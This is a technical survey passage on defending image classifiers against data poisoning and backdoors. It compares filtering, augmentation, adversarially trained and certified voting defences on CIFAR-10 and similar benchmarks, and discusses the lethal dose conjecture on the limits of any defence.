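Bullseye is an exception among clean-label attacks because it gathers its poisons around one point. With 500 poisons and a fixed extractor, Geiping and colleagues found that spectral signatures and activation clustering each cut its success rate from 100% to 0% while lowering accuracy by less than one point. They set the spectral filter using the exact number of poisons, which no real defender would know.

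How well these defences work depends on the trigger as well as the label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that clustering separates poisoned images from clean ones poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. According to Abbasi and colleagues, many older filters struggle with triggers that differ from image to image. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in 2018 that an attacker who knows which filter a defender uses can often design poisons that pass it.

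### Weakening poisons during training

Other defences monitor training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, a 2021 method that trains a clean model on poisoned data. A stamped trigger is such a simple cue that the loss on the poisons falls unusually fast in the first passes through the data. The method sets aside the images that the network learns fastest and then trains the network to unlearn them. This is the reverse of Yang and colleagues' check, in which an already accurate model has a high loss on a mislabelled poison. According to the survey, most defences of this kind remain largely ineffective against clean-label attacks.

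EPIC (2022) drops images whose gradients are isolated from those of other images. In Han and colleagues' tests, it removed most of the feature-collision and Bullseye poisons, but deleted about 9,200 images to do so. Against gradient matching, it deleted around 20,000 images, 40% of the training set, but removed only about 60 of the 500 poisons, while deleting as many images at random would have removed about 200.

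Strong data augmentation weakens poisons without trying to identify them. CutMix, for example, cuts a rectangle from one training image, pastes it into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to each image's share of the area. The training images then contain so many pasted patches that a small patch is no longer a reliable sign of one class.

Geiping and colleagues compared CutMix with several other defences on CIFAR-10. They stamped a 4 × 4 pixel patch on half the images in one class and left the labels correct. The patch was either random noise or a small browser logo. The accuracy and training time in the table are for the noise patch.

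| Defence | Success, noise patch | Success, logo | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% | 17 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 68.6% | 83.9% | 77.3% | 23 minutes |
| Activation clustering | 79.7% | 86.8% | 81.1% | 29 minutes |
| Deep k-NN | 73.3% | 77.0% | 91.3% | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| Differentially private training | 50.2% | 94.4% | 69.3% | 18 minutes |
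| CutMix | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% | 17 minutes |

CutMix was the only defence in the table that worked on both patches, and it took no extra time. The spectral and clustering filters did only harm, probably because they deleted many clean images. Augmentation is less dependable against optimised poisons. Gradient matching, for instance, regained most of its success once the crafting included random flips and crops.

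Differentially private training limits how much any few images can influence the weights. It shortens a gradient *g* that is longer than a limit *C*, using

clipped gradient = *g* · min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖),

and then adds random noise. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. The standard method clips each image's gradient separately, while Geiping and colleagues clipped the gradient of each batch.

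The noise also hides what the network should learn from clean images. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues could bring the success rate of gradient matching below 15% only by losing more than 20 points of CIFAR-10 accuracy. Against Bullseye with a fixed extractor, the strongest noise in their 2021 tests cut accuracy from 92.0% to 69.8%, and the attack still succeeded 85% of the time.

### Making poisons in order to resist them

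Ordinary adversarial training, which is used against dataset-wide noise, also protects against targeted poisons. But in the same Bullseye test, it lowered accuracy to 77.8% with a bound of 8/255 and to 59.0% with 16/255. Geiping and colleagues therefore developed a version that trains the classifier on poisons instead of evasion attacks.

For each batch of training images, the defender goes through these steps:

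1. Split the batch at random into stand-in poisons and stand-in targets. With a batch of 128 and the setting that worked best, about 96 images become poisons and 32 become targets.
2. Give the targets a wrong label, namely the most common label among the poisons.
3. Run a few steps of a known attack, such as gradient matching, to alter the poisons so that training on them would make the network give the targets that wrong label.
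4. Train the network on the altered poisons and the targets together, all with their correct labels.

The network thus trains on thousands of small poisoning attempts and learns to classify the targets correctly despite them. The defender needs no verified clean data and doesn't have to know which images a real attacker altered.

The defender can craft these poisons with much less computation than an attacker needs, because the defender has the model's current weights, while an attacker has to estimate them with a surrogate. Five steps per batch were enough, compared with about 240 for the attacks in the same tests. Training took more than 15,000 batches, so the defence is practical only because each poison takes so little computation. It added four hours to training. Running 240 steps on every batch would have added about eight days, and repeating MetaPoison's full procedure with 24 surrogates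 for each batch would be impractical.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network when the defender trains against the same attack that the attacker used. Arrows point from the undefended result to the defended one.

| Attack | Layers the victim trains | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% → 0% | 92.0% → 88.3% | 16 minutes → 4 hours 14 minutes |
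| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% → 10% | 86.1% → 81.3% | 28 minutes → 2 hours 7 minutes |
| Bullseye | All, fine-tuning | 80% → 0% | 91.9% → 88.5% | 17 minutes → 1 hour |
| Bullseye | Last only | 100% → 10% | 92.0% → 88.6% | 8 minutes → 40 minutes |

The attackers knew about the defence wherever the attack allowed it. For gradient matching, they trained their surrogate with the same defence, and in the fine-tuning tests they had the victim's exact pretrained network. The exception was MetaPoison, for which the researchers downloaded ready-made poisons. Most figures come from 20 trials, so an attack that failed in all 20 could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%.

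Training against one attack can also protect a model from others. Training against gradient matching cut the success rates of Bullseye and feature collision to 0% when the victim retrained only the last layer. It also cut Hidden Trigger's success rate from 55.6% to 3.3%, while training against Hidden Trigger itself cut it only to 24.8%. The defence was least effective against Convex Polytope, whose success rate fell from 90% to 40% in a separate test.

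Plots of the feature space suggest why the defence works. In a defended network, Bullseye's poisons no longer cluster around the target. If a poison does land near the target, the network classifies it as the target's class, as if the poison were mislabelled.

The protection depends on the share of each batch that is turned into poisons. The Bullseye attack still succeeded 90% of the time when that share was a quarter, and 70% when it was half. At three quarters, the attack's success rate fell to 10%, but the model's accuracy also dropped by about three percentage points.

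The method was less useful against visible patches. Optimising a patch for every batch took more than six hours, and the noise patch attack still succeeded 62.7% of the time. CutMix, which Geiping and colleagues regard as a special case of their defence, took 17 minutes and worked far better.

### Cleaning from two known poisons

*SAGE*, from October 2026, asks how much a defender gains from having already found a few poisons. Han and colleagues start with 22 verified images from the poisoned CIFAR-10 training set, two clean ones from each class and two poisons. They first train a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, so that images of the same class have similar features. The extractor then compares every other training image with the 22:

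estimated chance of poison = Σ exp(*τ* · *s*ⱼ) · *g*ⱼ / Σ exp(*τ* · *s*ⱼ).

Here *s*ⱼ is the similarity to verified image *j*, *g*ⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and *τ* sets how much more weight the closest images get. Suppose *τ* is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to every verified clean image. The estimate is 95% if its similarity to both verified poisons is 0.9, and 27% if that similarity is 0.6. SAGE removes every image whose estimate is at least 50%.

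Against feature collision, Bullseye and gradient matching, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every setting. It deleted 769 to 995 images, under 2% of the training set, so roughly a third to a half of the deleted images were clean. The attacks' success rate fell to 0% for feature collision and Bullseye, and to between 0% and 5% for gradient matching.

The defences may not account for all of the fall in gradient matching's success rate. Accuracy also fell by about four to seven points under all five defences in that test, even under deep k-NN, which deleted fewer than 250 of the 50,000 images. That is too few to explain the drop, so the defended networks were probably trained differently from the undefended ones, which may have lowered attack success too. The number of poisons SAGE found is better evidence of its effectiveness than the fall in attack success.

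Clean-label backdoors were harder to remove. Three of the four attacks in the next table come from *Wicked Oddities*, a 2025 method that keeps an existing trigger and chooses which images to put it on. Each attack altered 500 images, a tenth of one class. One defence, Confusion Training, adds mislabelled clean images so that the network fits only the poisons. Another, FLARE, examines activations in every hidden layer.

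| Attack success rate | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% | 13.1% |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 7.0% | 27.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended pattern | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 10.2% | 46.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG wave | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.2% | 34.0% |
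| *Clean accuracy, lowest to highest* | 94.5–95.2% | 90.2–94.7% | 90.5–94.3% | 91.5–94.8% | 45.9–55.1% | 92.8–94.9% |

FLARE stopped the attacks but ruined the classifier. SAGE best balanced stopping attacks with preserving the classifier, but the backdoor still worked on a quarter to almost half of triggered images, which is a serious fault. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 Bullseye poisons, but the attack succeeded in two of 20 trials, down from six.

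Unlike the other defences, SAGE also starts with the advantage of two known poisons, which somebody has to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that alter an image's features and keep its label. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, an inspector who recognises every poison would have to examine about 200 random images to find two. An inspector who recognises 14% of them would need about 1,400. SAGE therefore suits a developer who has already traced an incident to a few images better than one who only suspects an attack.

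Han and colleagues did not test what happens when the inspector mistakes a poison for a clean image, or when an attacker designs poisons with SAGE in mind. They also expect SAGE to work less well on pictures unlike everyday photographs, such as medical scans.

### What each side pays

A fixed trigger such as the checkerboard takes less than a tenth of a second to craft, but to search for it with spectral signatures or activation clustering, the defender has to train a network on the suspect data, scan every image and then train again. With SAGE, it takes about 30 minutes to train the extractor once and four minutes to scan 50,000 small images, plus the inspector's time. A defender has to check every dataset, even if nobody has poisoned it.

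The gap in computing time between attacker and defender is smaller for optimised poisons. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, gradient matching took about five minutes once the attacker had a surrogate model. Their defence added almost four hours to training, but an attacker accounting for it had to train a defended surrogate, which also took about four hours. The attacker can reuse that surrogate for many targets, while the defender has to spend the extra time on every new model.

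The gap between the compute needed to defend and to attack widens on large datasets if the attacker can download a surrogate model. Defended training took 16 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, 40 passes of ordinary training take roughly 54 GPU-hours on the hardware used for the *Witches' Brew* estimate. If the same ratio held there, one defended training run would take about 870 GPU-hours, while crafting the attack takes under four.

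A publisher of pretrained models could train with the defence once, so that users who keep the base network fixed don't have to repeat it. When Geiping and colleagues trained only the base network with their defence and then retrained the last layer in the ordinary way on poisoned data, the Bullseye attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% under full protection. Both stages used CIFAR-10, however, so the test doesn't show how much protection would remain on a new task.

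## Guarantees that count poisoned images

Most of the defences described so far rely on how particular poisons behave, such as forming a cluster in feature space, so an attacker who finds a new way to craft poisons may get past them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no set of poisons below a certain size can change the model's prediction for a given image, whatever the poisons look like. The proof assumes a limit only on the number of poisons, so faster ways of crafting them do not weaken it.

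### One vote for each part of the data

Most certified defences for image classifiers build on a method from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps:

1. Divide the training images into *k* parts by a fixed rule. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide the sum by *k* and use the remainder. With *k* = 250, an image whose values add up to 391,310 leaves a remainder of 60 and goes into part 60.
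2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Show each new image to all *k* classifiers and choose the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The rule that assigns each image to a part must depend only on that image. If the developer assigned images to the parts in rotation, one extra image near the start would move all the later ones to different parts and could change every classifier. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same classifier. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images within each part and fix the random numbers that training uses.

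Under these conditions, adding or removing one image changes one part, and so at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned image lets the attacker choose that vote.

### Why a lead of 50 votes survives 24 changes

Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a photo, with 140 choosing "dog", 90 choosing "cat" and 20 choosing other classes. The most damaging single change turns a vote for "dog" into a vote for "cat", which cuts the lead by two. After 24 such changes "dog" still wins by 116 to 114, so the result survives any 24 changes. A 25th could make it 115 each, and the answer would then depend on the tie rule.

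In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and another class has *n*₂, the number of changes the winner is sure to survive against that class is

(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down,

where *t* is 1 if the other class would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. The defender calculates this for every other class and keeps the smallest result, which is the certificate for that image. A certificate can't exceed *k*/2, because no class can lead by more than *k* votes.

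Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the original and adding a new version. The new version may have a different pixel sum and so fall into a different part. One classifier then loses a clean image while another gains a poisoned one, and both votes may change. A certificate of 24 therefore covers 24 added images but only 12 altered ones.

The argument also applies to data that is already poisoned, which matters because developers rarely know whether theirs is. If the classifiers trained on the suspect data vote 140 to 90, and the attacker made at most 24 changes, then training on the clean data would have given the same answer. The developer can't learn from the certificate how many changes the attacker made.

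### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

The next table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The third column gives the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified. The training times assume that one graphics processor trains the classifiers one after another.

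| Dataset | Classifiers | Changes certified for half the test images | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one classifier | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | None | 44.52% | 23.20% | 5 hours |
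| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% | 2.7 hours |

On MNIST the guarantee is substantial and lowers accuracy by a few points. On CIFAR-10 it covers nine changes, or four altered images, and accuracy falls to 70%, compared with about 94% for an ordinary 18-layer network trained on all the data. Levine and Feizi's older network design may explain part of that gap, but most of it probably comes from training each classifier on a small part of the data. With 1,000 classifiers, each learns ten classes from about 50 images.

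Training takes little extra computation, because the classifiers together process each image about as often as one ordinary network would. Classifying new pictures adds more, because each one has to pass through all 50 or 250 networks.

### Getting more out of the same votes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtains larger certificates by training several classifiers on each image. The method splits the data into *k* × *d* smaller parts, trains *k* × *d* classifiers and gives each part to *d* of them. Each classifier still learns from about 1/*k* of the data, and each poisoned image can still affect 1/*k* of the votes.

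The gain comes from checking how the affected classifiers already vote. Suppose a poison reaches four classifiers, of which two vote "dog", one "cat" and one "horse". Turning all four votes to "cat" cuts the lead of "dog" over "cat" by five votes. The original method counts a loss of two per classifier, or eight in total. On CIFAR-10, with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, the share of test images certified against ten changes rose from 46.44% to 50.31%. This required 1,600 classifiers instead of 50, and so about 32 times as much training.

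Another improvement, which needs less training, uses the votes for losing classes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two leading classes, in which every classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. In the dog example, suppose that 18 of the 20 classifiers that chose neither "dog" nor "cat" score "dog" higher than "cat". "Dog" then wins the second round 158 to 92 and survives 32 changes instead of 24. An attacker could also try to keep "dog" out of the second round or bring a third class into it, so the defender has to calculate how many changes "dog" survives against those attacks too and use the lowest number. In this example, those attacks take more changes. In some tests, adding a run-off to the original method beat Finite Aggregation with about a thirty-second of the training.

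### Flipped labels and pretrained models

The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. The developer can then trust the images and learn features from all of them without labels, so each classifier needs few labelled examples. A flipped label also counts as only one change, because the image stays in the same part. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels and kept 89.02% accuracy. FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor using only false labels, used 1,000 flips in its main test, twice the largest certificate that 1,000 classifiers can give.

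Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, dropped the assumption that one false label controls a classifier. They calculate how many label flips each classifier can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the vote. With one type of classifier on CIFAR-10, splitting the training set into ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 flips, while 1,000 parts gave 173. Both medians are below Levine and Feizi's 392, even though they leave out misclassified images, which would lower them further. The comparison is therefore better evidence that fewer parts can be enough than that the certificates have improved. A single model trained on the whole set kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real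 ones.

Pretrained models also reduce the need for labelled data. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts models trained on captioned pictures to new classes, using a few examples of each. In one such test on small photographs, it certified 96% accuracy against three poisoned images, compared with about 60% for Deep Partition Aggregation. The certificate covers only the examples used for adaptation, so the developer still has to trust the pretrained model.

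Other researchers certify a single training run instead of a vote, by bounding how far any permitted poisoning could move the network's weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) takes this approach. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), reports that voting handles larger models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting beyond images to networks of linked items.

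### Certificates against the smallest attacks

The Checkerboard backdoor by Yang and colleagues needed 20 altered CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the share of test images that the voting methods both classify correctly and certify against attacks of about that size. The last column is for Finite Aggregation with *k* = 250 and *d* = 16.

| Images altered | Changes | 50 classifiers | 250 classifiers | 4,000 overlapping classifiers |
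|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 46.44% | 44.31% | 46.52% |
| 10 | 20 | 19.36% | 34.01% | 37.56% |
| 20 | 40 | 0% | 18.99% | 22.00% |
| 25 | 50 | 0% | 13.55% | 15.79% |

Even the most compute-intensive of these defences certifies fewer than a quarter of the test images against 20 altered training images. None of them certifies any test image against 500, the number used in many CIFAR-10 experiments, because 500 altered images count as 1,000 changes, far above the limit of *k*/2.

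An image without a certificate may still be safe. The calculation assumes that losing one clean picture can change a classifier's vote, which must be rare, and that every poison succeeds completely. Twenty poisons can reach at most 20 of the 250 classifiers, so the real protection is probably better than the table suggests. Experiments can measure how much better, but only against attacks that somebody has tried.

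### A separate budget for every test image

Each certificate covers one test image, so the reported share of certified images assumes that the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned images for each test image. A real attacker has to use the same set for all of them. Suppose an attacker can poison enough images to change the model's answer on either of two test images, but not on both. Neither test image has a certificate, yet the model will still get at least one of them right.

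*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) both calculate certificates for a group of test inputs under one shared budget. Certifying images as a group makes little difference when the budget is one change. For 50 classifiers on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues certified 67.85% of images one by one and an accuracy of 68.79% for the test set as a whole. The gap should matter more for availability attacks, which have to change many answers at once.

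For a targeted attack on a single image, only that image's certificate counts, so a shared budget makes no difference.

### When the test image carries a trigger

The proof holds for any test image, including one with a trigger. If the vote on a picture of a dog with a trigger is 140 to 90, 24 changes to the training data can't alter the answer. But the guaranteed answer is only the one that clean training would have given, and the trigger alone may mislead a clean model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger doesn't work on a model trained on clean data. Checkerboard meets that condition fairly well, since its trigger rarely misled an unpoisoned network. However, the certificates in the table above are for clean test images, and the votes on triggered images may be closer.

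*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a guarantee that covers changes to the training data and the test image together. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the test image and counts the votes across them. The noise makes the original image and a slightly altered one harder to tell apart, which limits how much a small alteration can shift the vote.

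If 100 classifiers vote between two classes and the winning class gets 82% of the votes, ten changes to the training data can change the votes of ten classifiers. In the worst case, all ten had voted for the winning class, which then has 72 of the other 90 votes, or 80%. If the attacker also changes the test image by a straight-line distance of half the noise's standard deviation, that 80% can fall to 63% at worst. The winning class still has 63% of the 90 votes, or 57 of the total 100, so the prediction doesn't change.

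This works only for small changes to the test image. One of the paper's MNIST tests allowed a change of length 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a checkerboard with a bound of 10/255 has a length of about 1.1 on a digit image, more than five times as much. Sunglasses or a sticker would change the image far more. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues more generally that certificates of this kind don't cover physical triggers or ordinary features of a scene used as triggers.

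### The lethal dose conjecture

The low numbers on CIFAR-10 could mean that voting is a poor defence or that the task itself leaves little room for a better one. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on every possible defence. Suppose that the most data-efficient learning method needs *n* clean examples to classify a certain test image reliably. The conjecture is that with *N* training examples, no defence can tolerate more than about

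*N* / *n*

poisons, up to a constant factor. Beyond that, an attacker who knows what clean data looks like, and can both add and remove examples, can reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of a guess.

Intuitively, a learner needs about *n* examples to learn the task. If *N*/*n* of the *N* examples are poisoned, a random selection of *n* examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a sample of the size needed is no longer reliably clean.

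Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three simplified cases, for learners that have no built-in preference for particular labels:

- **Matching groups to names.** The learner can already sort images perfectly into *k* groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of *k* examples, and poisoning a share of about 1/*k* defeats any defence.
- **Pure memorisation.** There are *m* possible inputs whose labels have nothing to do with one another. The learner needs on the order of *m* examples, and the fatal share is about 1/*m*.
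- **Round clouds of points.** The examples of each class scatter evenly around an unknown centre. The closer a test point is to being equally far from two centres, the more examples the learner needs and the fewer poisons it can tolerate, in inverse proportion.

The first case is the most favourable for a defender because it assumes a perfect feature extractor. Even so, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the fatal share of poisoned images would be around a thousandth of the data, or roughly the size of one class.

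No one has proved the conjecture for real photographs and neural networks. If it holds for them, the number of changes that Deep Partition Aggregation tolerates is already within a constant factor of the best possible. Splitting *N* training images into parts of *n* gives *N*/*n* classifiers, and a class that wins by a fixed share of the votes survives a number of changes proportional to *N*/*n*. But the constant factor could matter in practice, since a defence that tolerated 90 changes where voting tolerates nine would also fit the conjecture.

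A learner that needs less data makes a stronger defence. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the classifiers with better data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, each classifier then reached about the same accuracy with half as many images, so the researchers could train twice as many classifiers, and the number of changes to the training set that the vote could withstand roughly doubled. On traffic signs, that number more than tripled.

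The conjecture also implies that a well-defended model becomes safer as its dataset grows, because *n* stays the same while *N* rises. Undefended models do not necessarily benefit, as the CLIP experiments with a fixed number of poisons showed. The limit may be too pessimistic for attacks on overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that the conjecture treats each test image separately, although the poisons that would change one answer may not affect another.
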